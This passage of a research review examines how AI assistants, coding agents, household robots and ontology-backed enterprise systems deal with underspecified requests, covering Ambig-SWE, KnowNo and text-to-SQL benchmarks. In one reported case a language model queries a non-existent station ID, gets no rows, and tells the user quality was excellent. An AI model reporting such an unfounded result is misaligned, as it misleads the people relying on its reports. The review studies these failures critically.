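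Dropped connections caused a different failure, in which Siri displayed "Something went wrong" and lost the context of the conversation. A follow-up such as "make it seven instead" would then have nothing to refer to. News Anyway also found that the first test version would not answer questions about physical activity, despite having access to the Health app, and attributed this to an early bug. None of these reports gives a rate, so they can't show whether the new Siri misinterprets requests more or less often than the old one.

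### Whether coding agents ask

An assistant with mandatory fields asks a question whenever one is empty. A language model has no such fields unless somebody supplies them, and it may guess instead. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents that repair software. These agents choose between interrupting the user and guessing, much as a robot that can ask for help does.

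The study used 500 reports of real faults in Python programs from a standard test, SWE-bench Verified. Human reviewers had already confirmed that each report contained enough information. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a short summary, keeping the technical terms but removing much of the detail. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user. It could answer the agent's questions only from the full report, except that it could also say which files needed changing. Otherwise, it replied that it didn't have the information.

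The first experiment measured how much asking helps. Agents worked from the full report, from the summary alone, or from the summary while required to question the user. All six models repaired significantly more faults when they asked than with the summary alone, with relative gains of up to 74 percent. When asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with the full report, compared with 59 percent for DeepSeek-V2 and 54 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. But Claude Sonnet 4 also took more steps when it asked, averaging 75 with questions and 65 without.

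These gains may understate the value of asking, because a model that already knows the fix has little need to consult the user. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes supplied missing details from its own knowledge, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that some models had seen the bugs in training.

In the second experiment, the agents had to decide for themselves whether to ask questions. Each received either a full report or a summary, and the researchers recorded whether it asked anything within its first three turns. A neutral prompt told the agent it could ask if something was unclear, while a strong prompt told it that asking was critical to success. The table gives, for each model, the share of summaries on which it failed to ask and the share of full reports on which it asked needlessly.

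| Model | Failed to ask, neutral | Asked needlessly, neutral | Failed to ask, strong | Asked needlessly, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Stronger encouragement to ask questions mostly made Llama ask about everything, and it made DeepSeek ask less. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, but its accuracy was still 50 percent because half the reports needed no question. It does about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 on the standard repair test, so a model can evidently be good at the task without asking questions when it should. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that models need training in when to ask, and that better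 prompts won't be enough.

The even split between full and incomplete reports also makes models that ask too readily look better than they are. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best with a third, moderate prompt, under which it failed to ask on 9 percent of incomplete reports and asked needlessly on 24 percent of full ones. If only ten requests in a hundred lacked something and these rates held, it would ask about nine of those ten and about 22 of the other 90, so most of its questions would be unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4 with the strong prompt would ask about eight of the ten and about three of the other 90.

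How useful an agent's questions were also depended on what it did before asking. The Claude Sonnet models searched the program first, then asked the user about four questions on average, mainly about how the software should behave. When forced to ask, Qwen 3 Coder asked six, some of which it could have answered from the code. Even when the user told it which files to change, it often searched for them anyway. DeepSeek's questions were often so technical that the user couldn't answer them, while Llama asked vague ones such as "Are there any existing workarounds?"

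Results may well differ in ordinary use. The simulated user was probably more patient than a real one, and the summaries lacked the code snippets and error messages that people often include even in incomplete reports. The summaries also looked so different from the full reports that a model could have learned to ask whenever a report was short, without working out what was missing. Even Claude Sonnet 4's best result may therefore overstate how well it would notice one missing detail in a long request. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may ask more readily.

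Despite its name, Ambig-SWE tests underspecification rather than ambiguity, a distinction Vijayvargiya and colleagues also draw. An agent that notices a missing error message might still play the soundtrack when asked for *The Hunger Games*, because nothing in that request looks incomplete.

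## Household robots: filling in what an instruction leaves out

A household robot has to settle many details that its owner never mentions. Nyga and Beetz, in *Cloud-based Probabilistic Knowledge Services for Instruction Interpretation*, compare "fill the kettle with water" with "fill a cup with coffee". The two sentences have the same grammar, but the robot has to hold the kettle under a tap and pour the coffee from a pot. Neither sentence mentions a tap or a pot, so the robot needs another source for that information.

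### Probabilistic Robot Action Cores

In *Everything robots always wanted to know about housework*, Nyga and Beetz (2012) analyzed a large collection of household instructions from the web and concluded that robots need separate knowledge about each kind of action. They stored this knowledge in what they called Probabilistic Robot Action Cores. Each core describes one action and lists its roles, an idea they partly took from FrameNet. Pouring, for example, has roles for the substance, the container it comes from, the container it goes into and the quantity. An action is complete only when every role has a value, so an empty role marks something the speaker left out.

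The meeting assistant built with Active asked the user about each missing part. An action core instead supplies the most probable value. People label a few example instructions by hand, and from these the program learns which concepts tend to occur together in an action's roles. If the substance is wine, the source is probably a bottle and the destination a glass. If it is water, the source is more likely to be a tap. For an empty role, the program looks for

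$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c}\; P(\,c \text{ fills the role} \mid \text{the action and the roles already filled}\,)$$

where $c$ ranges over the concepts in WordNet, more than 117,000 of them.

The main worked example is a laboratory order, "Neutralize 75 ml of hydrochloric acid":

1. A grammar program works out that "acid" is the object of "neutralize", and the verb activates the core for neutralization.
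2. That core has one role for an acid and one for a base. Hydrochloric acid fills the first, and the base is missing.
3. The most probable base, given this acid, is sodium hydroxide.
4. The robot has no plan for neutralizing as such, because it is a chemical process and not a movement. The program therefore looks for an action that achieves it, and finds adding one substance to another.
5. Adding has no plan either, since people add things in many ways. For a small and exact amount, the most probable way is to use a pipette, and the robot does have a plan for that.

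For "add one liter of water," the program would instead choose the tap or pouring at the last step. A person can read every intermediate result, though the probabilities come from training and were not written by hand.

The order in the example also leaves out concentration. It gives the volume of the acid, but the amount of base needed depends on how concentrated both liquids are. The core for neutralization has no role for concentration, so no role is left empty to prompt the robot to find out. An ontology can lack a role just as it can lack a word sense, and in both cases the resulting plan still looks complete.

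Action cores also handle ambiguous words. "Cup" is a drinking vessel in "fill a cup with milk" and a measure in "add a cup of milk", and the program chooses the sense and role of each word together. Calculating everything at once would take too long, so the program first chooses the action, then the senses and roles of the words in the sentence, and finally the values of the missing roles. A wrong choice of sense can therefore lead to a wrong value for a missing role.

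### Objects that were not in the examples

A handful of labeled instructions can't mention every object in a kitchen. Nyga and Beetz (2015), in *Reasoning about Unmodelled Concepts*, get around this by letting what the program has learned about one concept apply, in weaker form, to its neighbors in WordNet. They measure nearness with a standard formula:

$$\mathrm{sim}(c_1, c_2) = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{depth}(\text{nearest shared ancestor})}{\mathrm{depth}(c_1) + \mathrm{depth}(c_2)}$$

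Depth is a concept's distance from the top of the hierarchy, counting the top concept as depth 1. In the household ontology from the start of this report, MOUSE-ANIMAL and a new HAMSTER concept are both at depth 3 and share ANIMAL at depth 2, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. MOUSE-ANIMAL and MOUSE-DEVICE share only PHYSICAL-OBJECT, so their similarity is 0.33.

Their smallest example has two learned rules, that parrots fly with a probability of 0.9 and that mammals fly with a probability of 0.1. The program then has to judge whether Fred, a turkey, can fly, although neither rule mentions turkeys. Each rule has a weight, the logarithm of its odds, and the program multiplies that weight by the similarity. With a similarity of 0.90 to parrots and 0.01 to mammals, the sum is

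$$0.90 \cdot \ln 9 + 0.01 \cdot \ln \tfrac{1}{9} \approx 1.96$$

which corresponds to a probability of about 88 percent. A creature that resembled neither parrots nor mammals would get a sum of zero and a probability of 50 percent, which is a sensible way to express ignorance.

The same calculation would give a penguin about the same chance of flying as a turkey if WordNet placed both equally close to parrots. The penguin would need an explicit exception, as Tweety did. Using similarity in a hierarchy means guessing that neighbors behave alike, which is a good guess for most kitchen objects. After training on "fill a cup with milk" and "add a cup of milk", the program can infer that in "fill water into the pot", water is the substance and the pot is the destination, because water is a liquid like milk and a pot is a container like a cup. It also gives significant probability to filling a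 spoon, which suits a dose of medicine better than a drink.

No accuracy figure exists for whole instructions. Nyga and Beetz explain that a large evaluation is nearly impossible because the available collections of instructions don't record what a robot should do in response. Their system had 12 action cores for cooking and chemistry. In his dissertation, *Interpretation of Natural-language Robot Instructions* (2017), Nyga connected the system to a simulator that could carry out the plans.

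### When the robot's knowledge of its surroundings is incomplete

A correct plan can still fail if the robot can't see an object it needs, such as milk inside a fridge. In the 2018 paper *Grounding Robot Plans from Natural Language Instructions with Incomplete World Knowledge*, Nyga, Roy and colleagues combined the earlier approach with input from a robot's cameras. They trained the model on 30 cooking instruction sheets and five descriptions of household tasks, and tested it on 19 high-level instructions from the website wikiHow, such as "prepare a milkshake", in scenes that also contained four irrelevant objects.

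| What the robot had to cope with | Correct plans | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| The scene has a more specific object than the plan names (an apple for "fruit") | 96% | 62% |
| A needed object is out of sight, and the robot must say where to look | 70% | 42% |
| The robot has no description of the task and must get one from a person | 48% | none |

The comparison method chose whichever object or place had the most similar word vector. Those vectors came from a 2014 technique that gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so the result is weak evidence about current language models. Each row is also based on only 50 examples.

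The last row is the most relevant to missing knowledge. When the robot can't break a task into steps, it classifies the task as unknown and asks. In the demonstration, a person says "Prepare breakfast", the robot asks what they want, and they say "I want cereal and a fruit". The robot then fills in the rest itself. The only fruit in view is an apple. Cereal usually goes with milk, so the plan includes milk. Milk is usually in the fridge, so the robot opens the fridge to look. If the milk isn't there, the model recalculates where else it might be.

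The robot puts milk on the table because instruction sheets typically include it, even though the person never asked for it. Most people would be glad of the milk, but someone who eats cereal dry doesn't need it. The robot asks only when it lacks a procedure, never when it has a likely value that might be wrong for this person. The 48 percent test required the robot to notice the gap, understand the description it received and plan correctly, so the single figure doesn't show which of these failed.

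### KnowNo: when to ask

KnowNo, short for "know when you don't know", starts from a likely value for the missing detail, which may be wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues built it at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, when language models were new as robot planners, and described it in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). It has no list of roles or concepts. A language model reads a description of the scene, the instruction and a few examples, then writes four possible next steps, labeled A to D. The program always adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the five, and the program records the probability the model gives each one.

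Those probabilities can't be taken at face value, because language models are often confident and wrong. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how improbable an option must be before the program may drop it. It needs a calibration set, which is a collection of scenes for which people have marked the right option. Each scene gets a score,

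$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat{f}(x_i)_{y_i}$$

where $\hat{f}(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the probability that the model gave to the right option $y_i$ in scene $x_i$. A high score means that the model thought little of the right answer. If the owner will accept a failure rate of $\epsilon$ and there are $N$ scenes, the program sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

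as $\hat{q}$. (The brackets mean rounding up.) In a new scene, it keeps every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat{q}$. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

As an invented example, take nine calibration scenes in which the model gave the right option probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. The owner wants success in 80 percent of cases, so $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, and the threshold is therefore 0.30. Now the robot sees two bowls and hears "Place the bowl in the microwave", an instruction that Ren and colleagues also use:

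| Option | Probability | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| A. Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | yes |
| B. Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.36 | yes |
| C. Put the plate in the microwave | 0.07 | no |
| D. Open the microwave and wait | 0.03 | no |
| E. An option not listed here | 0.06 | no |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the model had given the plastic bowl 0.85, the robot would have gone ahead without asking. It would also have gone ahead if the model had given the metal bowl 0.75 and the plastic one 0.15, possibly damaging the microwave. The target of 80 percent allows for some such cases. Raising the target to 90 percent would lower the threshold to 0.10, so the plastic bowl, at 0.15, would stay on the list and the robot would ask.

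KnowNo differs from all the systems with a fixed list because it includes option E, which the people marking the calibration scenes choose when none of the four written options is right. Gaps in the list therefore count toward the threshold, as every other kind of error does. If E is among the options that remain and is correct, the person tells the robot what to do. The corrected WordNet test had no such option.

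### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that, over many new scenes, the robot will complete at least the promised share of tasks with the person's help. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration scenes and made the threshold slightly stricter, so that the guarantee holds with 99 percent confidence for the particular scenes they collected. The guarantee does not apply to each instruction or each type of instruction, so a robot that meets an 85 percent target overall could fail most orders involving medicine if such orders are rare.

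The guarantee also depends on several conditions:

- New scenes must come from the same mix of situations as the calibration scenes. A household that calibrates its robot and then buys a pet mouse has changed the mix.
- The person must answer the robot's questions correctly.
- The text description must include the relevant objects. If the camera software misses the plastic bowl, the model can't offer it.
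- The robot must be physically able to carry out the step it chose.

The system can meet its target success rate even with a poor language model. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, it favored options D and E regardless of their content, yet the system still chose correctly in 87 percent of cases, against a target of 85 percent. The robot needed help in 86 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent with PaLM-2L, a Google model. With current models, it would presumably ask the owner fewer questions.

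In trials with a real robot in an office kitchen, PaLM-2L without help chose a correct step 62 percent of the time. With KnowNo it did so 87 percent of the time, but the robot completed only 76 percent of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct choice, for example by dropping an object. A simpler rule, which keeps adding options until their combined probability passes a set total, also reached 87 percent but asked for help in 81 percent of cases. The instructions included puzzles of the kind Cyc's staff collected. In one, the model is told that an apple and a bottle of water are on the counter, that "it is rotten" and that the robot should dispose of it, and has to work out what "it" is.

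Longer tasks are harder because one wrong step changes everything that follows. Ren and colleagues score a sequence by its least certain correct step and apply the resulting threshold at every step. They tested this on a robot arm sorting toy food for a simulated person who liked fruit and eggs and disliked candy. They told the model only some of these preferences. With a target success rate of 75 percent, the robot completed 74 percent of the tasks, compared with 38 percent without help. It asked for help at 58 percent of the steps and at least once in 92 percent of the trials, which is more often than most people would accept from a kitchen robot.

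Guaranteeing a success rate doesn't limit how many questions a robot asks, since a robot that asked about everything could meet any target. KnowNo does try to keep the lists of options short, but the help rates don't separate necessary questions from needless ones. Telling them apart requires testing the robot on clear instructions as well as ambiguous ones, as in the experiment with coding agents. AmbiK, a 2025 set of kitchen tasks built for this purpose, pairs each ambiguous task with an unambiguous counterpart.

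An outsider can check more of KnowNo than of an ordinary language model. KnowNo records the options, their probabilities and the threshold, though not why the metal bowl got a probability of 0.36. Calibration also serves as a check on the outcome before the robot starts work. Labelling 400 scenes for it took about an hour and a half for single steps and four hours for longer tasks, whereas the ontology that McShane and Nirenburg's agents use took decades to build.

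### Correcting the robot's picture of the room

An instruction can reveal that the robot has misidentified something. If a person says "Pick up the apple to the right of the black mug" and the robot sees only a pear there, the camera software most likely mislabeled the fruit. In *Learning from Implicit Information in Natural Language Instructions for Robotic Manipulations*, Can, Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues (2019) designed a robot arm whose software keeps a symbolic record of every object in view, with a probability for each possible label. The software revises the labels when an instruction makes better sense under different ones.

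Suppose the camera software gives the object a 65 percent chance of being a pear and a 35 percent chance of being an apple. Suppose the language component would pick out this object with a probability of 0.9 if it were an apple and 0.1 if it were a pear. Multiplying gives 0.315 for the apple and 0.065 for the pear, so the chance that it is an apple rises to about 83 percent. The robot can pick up the right fruit and correct its record without asking a question.

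The software recognizes 101 kinds of kitchen object, so two objects have 10,201 possible combinations of labels. To keep the calculation manageable, Can and colleagues consider only the two most likely labels for each object, so the method can't correct an object whose true label isn't one of those two. The method also assumes that the speaker names objects correctly, so someone who calls a pear an apple would make a correct record less accurate.

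### A model that robot and person share

Kwok, Fernando and colleagues, in *Explicit World Models for Reliable Human-Robot Collaboration* (January 2026), would extend such a record to an entire joint task. They object to the current preference for training one large network to control a robot from camera input to motor commands. With that approach, reliability depends entirely on the network having learned the right behavior for every situation. They think this may be unworkable around people, whose instructions are ambiguous and whose wishes change during the work, so that what counts as reliable depends on what the person is trying to do at that moment.

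They propose that the robot and the person together build and update an explicit model of the situation as they work. This model would serve as common ground, a term from the study of conversation for participants' shared understanding of their task and surroundings. The robot would draw on gestures and gaze as well as words. In earlier work, members of the group found that taking account of where a person points, weighted by distance, considerably reduced ambiguity in spoken instructions. For example, if someone says "the mouse" while pointing at a desk, the robot hardly needs an ontology to tell which kind of mouse they mean.

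Kwok and colleagues argue that such a model resolves ambiguity by committing the robot to an interpretation. This is useful because people can dispute an interpretation they can read. If the shared model lists "the bowl" as the metal one, the owner can object before the microwave starts, and the correction stays in the model for the next request, whereas KnowNo uses a person's answer to settle the next step. But the owner has to look at the model to find out whether an interpretation is wrong, and answering a question about bowls may be easier than reviewing the robot's entire model of the kitchen.

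They do not want to return to writing everything by hand, and they concede that most symbolic approaches depend heavily on handcrafting and "are unable to scale to represent the complexities of real worlds". Their own 2020 system, which combined neural perception with symbolic reasoning, did well on their test of questions about joint tasks but made errors in unfamiliar scenes. They look instead to hybrids such as NeSyC, in which a language model proposes general rules from experience and a logic program checks them. The model must also be light enough to update in real time yet rich enough to represent a social situation, which they present as an unsolved problem.

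This position paper reports no experiments of its own. But a model built in one kitchen would need to cover only that kitchen, much as Kilgarriff expected a program's lexicon to cover only the program's task.

### Explaining what the robot did

An ontology can also help after a robot has acted. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) uses one to explain how a robot's latest piece of work compares with earlier ones. The robot and a human partner inspected the surfaces of cases for computer drives, in a laboratory copy of an industrial job. For each run, the software records how long the plan took, how many tasks it had and its cost, which here meant how much the person had to intervene.

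The software labels each value typical or atypical by finding the narrowest range that contains a chosen share of past values. If five runs took 40, 41, 42, 43 and 60 seconds and the share is 80 percent, the narrowest range that holds four of them is 40 to 43 seconds, so the 60-second run is atypical. A logical rule counts a whole plan as typical only if all its values are. The ontology uses these facts to produce an accurate but long-winded account, which a language model then rewrites. The rewritten versions were shorter, scored better for readability and stayed close to the original meaning.

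These are automatic measures of text, so they don't show whether a factory worker would understand the robot better. The design has an advantage over asking a language model to explain itself, because anyone can check the rewritten explanation against the facts in the ontology. But those facts describe the plan the robot carried out, so a worker who asked why it had inspected the wrong case could learn that the run took longer than usual, but not how the robot had understood the order.

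## Ontologies as a check on language models in industry

A factory or an insurance company has its own names for machines, products and accounts, few of which appear in the public text used to train language models. Several companies therefore use a language model to read requests and an ontology to limit what the terms in them may refer to. If the model produces a term outside the ontology, ordinary program code rejects it before the system acts on it. Lenat and Marcus proposed a similar arrangement for Cyc, but the companies' ontologies are far smaller, and each covers only one plant or one database.

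### A machine that the plant does not have

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a case from a simulated aerospace plant with six stations on its line. A user asked for trends in "non-conformance", meaning parts that fail inspection, at the bonding station. The language model queried the database for BOND-1, a station that does not exist. The bonding station's identifier is S4. The query ran without an error but returned no results, and the model reported that quality at the station was excellent. The station actually had the highest rate of non-conformance reports on the line that week.

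The model had understood the request, which has only one sensible reading in this plant. It lacked the identifier and made up a plausible one. Chethan's design guards against this in three steps:

1. *Resolve.* The program looks up the identifier in the ontology. BOND-1 isn't there, so the program refuses the call and returns the valid identifiers, S1 to S6. The model tries again with S4.
2. *Contextualize.* The entry for S4 supplies the defects that can occur there, the certification that bonding requires and the station's place in the line. The program uses these facts to build the query.
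3. *Annotate.* The result carries this context and the version number of the ontology, so a later reader can tell which definitions produced it.

The ontology is a file of about 700 lines containing 45 lists, tables and settings. It does no logical inference, which Chethan gave up to make lookups fast and to let plant engineers write the file themselves.

The lookup catches only identifiers that don't exist. If the model had queried S3, the riveting station, the call would have gone through. In a plant with two bonding stations, the lookup would accept either identifier, and the model would have to choose between them.

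Returning the list of valid identifiers can also hide a gap in the file. Suppose the plant installs a second bonding station and nobody adds it to the file. Someone asks about "the new bonding station", the model tries BOND-2, and the program rejects it and returns S1 to S6. The model may well choose S4, and the user then gets accurate figures for the wrong machine. An extra option for "none of these", like the one in KnowNo, would let the model report the gap.

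### The Siemens test

Chethan, who works for Siemens, tested the design on 72 questions, one for each of 12 analysis tools in each of six simulated businesses, from drug manufacturing to warehousing. One model, Qwen3-32B, answered every question twice, once with tools that accepted any text as an identifier and once with tools that accepted only identifiers from the ontology. Without the restriction, 31 of the 72 calls contained an invented identifier, and 14 returned the correct result. With the restriction, no calls contained an invented identifier, and all 72 returned the correct result.

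The zero follows from the design, because the tools accept nothing else. The 43 percent depends on the model, as Chethan warns, and larger or newer models may invent fewer names. The account of the failures is also inconsistent. In the text, 27 of the 31 invented identifiers returned nothing, but the table of results lists 27 empty results as a separate group. The total comes to 72 only if the groups are separate.

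A bigger weakness is the choice of comparison. Chethan concedes that a plain list of permitted values would probably have prevented most of the errors, and ordinary tool interfaces already support such lists. The test therefore doesn't show what the ontology's relations add, such as the link from S4 to its certification. Chethan judged their value informally. The test also included no deliberately ambiguous questions, such as a request about "the third station", so it provides little evidence about choosing between readings.

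Chethan estimates that writing the ontology for a new industry takes four to eight hours once the facts are known, plus one to three days of research. McShane and Nirenburg's ontology took three decades. But Chethan's team invented all six simulated businesses, and five of them had only six stations. A real plant can have thousands of pieces of equipment, some with inherited names that nobody has documented. Chethan accepts that finding out what belongs in the ontology is then often harder than writing it. People also have to agree on the contents, and two business units may define "cycle time" differently.

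Chethan's reply to the objection that neural networks learn such structure by themselves is that implicit structure is "not auditable", because nobody can ask a network to show its hierarchy of equipment. The paper argues this without testing it. An explicit ontology does make the catalogue easier to audit, since an inspector can open the file and see that it has no second bonding station. It helps less with auditing the derivation. A log can record that the program refused BOND-1 and accepted S4, but the step from "the bonding station" to S4 still happens inside the model.

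Chethan's point about regulation is more convincing. A certification requirement applies because an authority has declared it, so a network that has learned that bonding tends to need certification can't replace a record that this station needs it.

### Questions to an insurance database

Companies have more often measured how well a related design works on business databases. In the direct method, a language model reads the names of tables and columns and writes a query in SQL, the standard database language. The alternative is to define the business's terms first. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, calls such a set of definitions a semantic layer. The layer maps business concepts to the tables and restricts how a query may combine them.

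In an early comparison, *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023) tested GPT-4 with 43 questions about 13 insurance tables. The model answered correctly 16.7 percent of the time when it wrote SQL from the table definitions alone, and 54.2 percent of the time when it instead wrote queries using the terms of an ontology of claims, policies and payments. On questions that needed more than four tables, the SQL method never succeeded, while the ontology method succeeded a little over a third of the time.

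GPT-4 also made different errors with the ontology. In SQL, it invented columns, values and links between tables. With the ontology, it followed relations by the wrong route or in the wrong direction, but Sequeda and colleagues found no invented concepts. They couldn't explain the difference, since both prompts had the same structure.

In one example, GPT-4 was asked for all claims by "claim number", a name that fits two of the columns reasonably well. When it wrote SQL, it returned Claim_Identifier, although the company keeps its claim numbers in company_claim_number. With the ontology, it made the same mistake and again returned an internal identifier.

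All three researchers worked for data.world, whose platform ran the queries, and they concluded that companies should invest in knowledge graphs, which are databases organized by an ontology. They did publish the questions and data so that others could repeat the test. They left ambiguous and unanswerable questions for a later version of the test.

Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, repeated part of the test with newer models. They also have a commercial interest, since they work for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer. In their version, the model only picks from predefined measures and categories, and a fixed program writes the SQL. They used 11 of the original questions and ran each 20 times. Three of the 11 required links across more tables than the layer could express.

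| Questions | SQL, GPT-4 (2023) | SQL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SQL, GPT-5.3-Codex | Layer, GPT-4 (2023) | Layer, either 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 covered by the layer | 26.9% | 62.5% | 51.2% | 83.1% | 100% |
| 3 not covered | 48.3% | 70.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All 11 | 32.7% | 64.5% | 64.5% | 60.5% | 72.7% |

The layer covers eight of the 11 questions, and in 2026 the models answered all eight correctly, for an overall score of 72.7 percent. Better models can't raise that score, because the layer scores zero on the other three "regardless of year or model", according to dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* (2026). GPT-5.3-Codex got those three right every time when it wrote SQL freely. Over all 11 questions, the layer's lead fell from 28 percentage points in 2023 to eight in 2026.

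Ganz and Perigaud think how a system fails matters more than its score. When the layer fails, the user sees an error message, whereas a faulty SQL query can return a believable wrong number. This is a good reason to use the layer for a company's published figures. But they also claim that it "never silently returns wrong data", which their design can't guarantee, because the model still selects what the program calculates. If a company has defined both policies and policyholders, and the model picks the wrong one, the user gets an accurate count of the wrong thing. In a preliminary comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 answered only about 87 percent of the covered questions correctly, and Ganz and Perigaud don't explain the rest.

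They then asked a language model to write as few additional data models as possible to make all 11 questions answerable. It wrote three, which joined some of the tables, and the layer's scores rose to 98.2 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 percent with GPT-5.3-Codex. Direct SQL also improved with the new tables, to 90.0 and 84.1 percent, so better-organized data accounts for part of the gain. The language model was also told which questions to cover, so a new question might still fall outside the layer.

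### Definitions without enforcement

Some of the benefit doesn't require an ontology. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026), Rumiantsau and Fokeev of Cube, another seller of semantic layers, tested a document of about 2,200 tokens (units of text, mostly words or parts of words) in which an analyst had explained a retail company's data. The document was plain text in the prompt, and nothing forced a model to follow it.

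The document settled several ambiguities. "Sales" could mean online sales or sales through all channels, and the document made online sales the default. "Region" could mean where the customer lives or where the store is. "Last quarter" needed a reference date, because the data ended in 2009. The document also warned that the inventory table contained daily counts. Without this warning, models often added up every day's counts and reported about a thousand times the real stock.

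On 99 questions, the document raised accuracy from 50.5 to 67.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, from 46.5 to 68.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 45.5 to 68.7 percent for GPT-5.4. The differences between the models were too small to be statistically reliable. Writing down the company's conventions helped more than switching models, but almost a third of the answers were wrong even with the document.

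Part of this gain was inevitable. The test deliberately included questions that depended on the company's conventions, and a model without the document had to guess those conventions because it had one attempt and no chance to ask. Rumiantsau and Fokeev see an advantage in replacing inconsistent guesses with a written convention, but the convention also resolves an ambiguity the same way for everyone, even when a user means something else. A store manager who asks for "sales by region" and means the store's region will always get sales by the customer's region.

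### Valid but incomplete

An ontology can also restrict what a language model writes. In *Tacit Knowledge Extraction via Logic Augmented Generation and Active Inference*, Lamazzi, Gangemi and colleagues (2026) gave five language models an ontology for repair instructions, with classes for steps, operations, tools and the parts being repaired. The models had to produce a graph of the procedure in each of three iFixit videos, using only those classes and working from the video or its transcript. The videos covered an iPhone battery, a Pixel display and the speaker of a Sega Game Gear. A program then checked each graph against the ontology's rules.

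Every graph complied fully, and every tool and part in the graphs matched a list that experts had made from the videos. But models working from transcripts found only 57 to 81 percent of the listed tools and 50 to 81 percent of the listed parts. Models usually did better with the video, though Gemini 3.1 Pro still found only 59 percent of the parts.

The two results are compatible because a validity check tests the statements that are in a graph. If someone deletes the statement that a certain operation uses tweezers from a graph that passes, the graph will still pass, because the remaining statements are as valid as before. A rule that every operation must have a tool would detect this deletion, but it would also reject operations that people do by hand, and it wouldn't detect that a whole operation was missing. Lamazzi and colleagues included some rules of this kind. For example, their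 program stopped if a graph contained no steps. Finding less obvious omissions requires an independent record of what the graph should contain, which in this study was the experts' list.

A concept missing from the ontology is even harder to detect. The prompt told the models not to introduce new classes, so if the ontology had had no class for tools, every model would have left tools out of its graph, and every graph would still have been fully compliant.

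Lamazzi and colleagues recovered much of the missing content with a second prompt, which told the model to infer what an operation must involve even if the narrator never mentions it. For example, the instruction "Lay the bracket that covers the connectors back on" doesn't specify a tool. The model inferred tweezers, on the grounds that people typically use them to position small brackets and screws, and the video shows the technician using them. After this step, all the models scored above 0.95 on a measure that combines correctness and completeness.

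Here the language model's learned knowledge made up for what the literal extraction had left out. But the evidence comes from only three videos, and the models may well have been trained on iFixit's written guides to similar repairs. They would not have that advantage with a factory's unpublished procedures.

### When a language model writes the ontology

If omissions are the main problem, a language model might write a fuller ontology than people have time to write. Talukder, Mridul and Seneviratne (2026), in *Towards Automated Ontology Generation from Unstructured Text*, tried this with two methods on two artificial life insurance contracts of about 2,000 words each. In the direct method, a language model wrote the ontology page by page. In the other, it took on four roles in turn: listing the concepts and rules on a page, planning how to represent them, writing the entries and checking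 the result.

For each contract, a language model had first written about 150 questions that the ontology should be able to answer, with the expected answers. Another program then queried the finished ontology, and a language model scored the results. On one contract, the direct method averaged 63 percent and the four roles 62 percent. On the other, they averaged 40 and 44 percent. A panel of five language models rated the design of the four-role ontologies much higher, but those ontologies were hardly easier to query.

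These scores probably understate what the ontologies contained. If the expected answer was "the Policy" and a query returned that policy's identifier, the scoring model often marked it wrong. On a less strict test, in which a model answered from relevant parts of the ontology, the four-role versions scored 71 and 55 percent. Many questions still went unanswered, even though both methods had the questions in advance as requirements.

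The automatic checks covered only syntax and logical consistency, so they missed the same kind of error as the check on the repair graphs. Talukder and colleagues give the example of an ontology that records a payment of 5,000 without a currency. The entry is well formed and contradicts nothing, but a beneficiary can't tell from it how much money to expect. In the direct method, the program that fixed errors never reread the contract, so it couldn't have restored the currency. Sometimes it couldn't fix the syntax either, and it kept adding commas and semicolons until somebody stopped the run.

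Using generated questions to measure coverage has another problem. If the language model overlooks an exclusion clause when it writes the questions, it is also less likely to include the clause in the ontology, and no question will reveal the omission. The scores therefore measure how well the ontology covers what the model identified in the contract.

Talukder and colleagues ran each method only once per contract, with a model of about 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Better models would probably score higher. In the dbt Labs test, the three data models show that a language model can fill gaps in an existing layer, but people had supplied the questions and the correct answers. The software company Bodo reports 220 correct answers out of 220 on the same 11 questions (Muller-Molina, 2026, *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark*).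 Its program extracted the information about the database automatically, without hand-modeling. This is a vendor's own result on a small public test, and neither test shows what happens with questions that nobody has written down beforehand.

### Who vouches for an entry

Someone who disputes an entry in a hand-written ontology can ask its author what it was meant to cover, but an entry from a language model has no author to ask. Lamazzi and colleagues partly make up for this by keeping inferred facts separate from observed ones and attaching a justification and a confidence score to each inferred fact, so that a person can check it. However, the same model produces the inference, the justification and the score, and the scores are not calibrated the way KnowNo's probabilities are.

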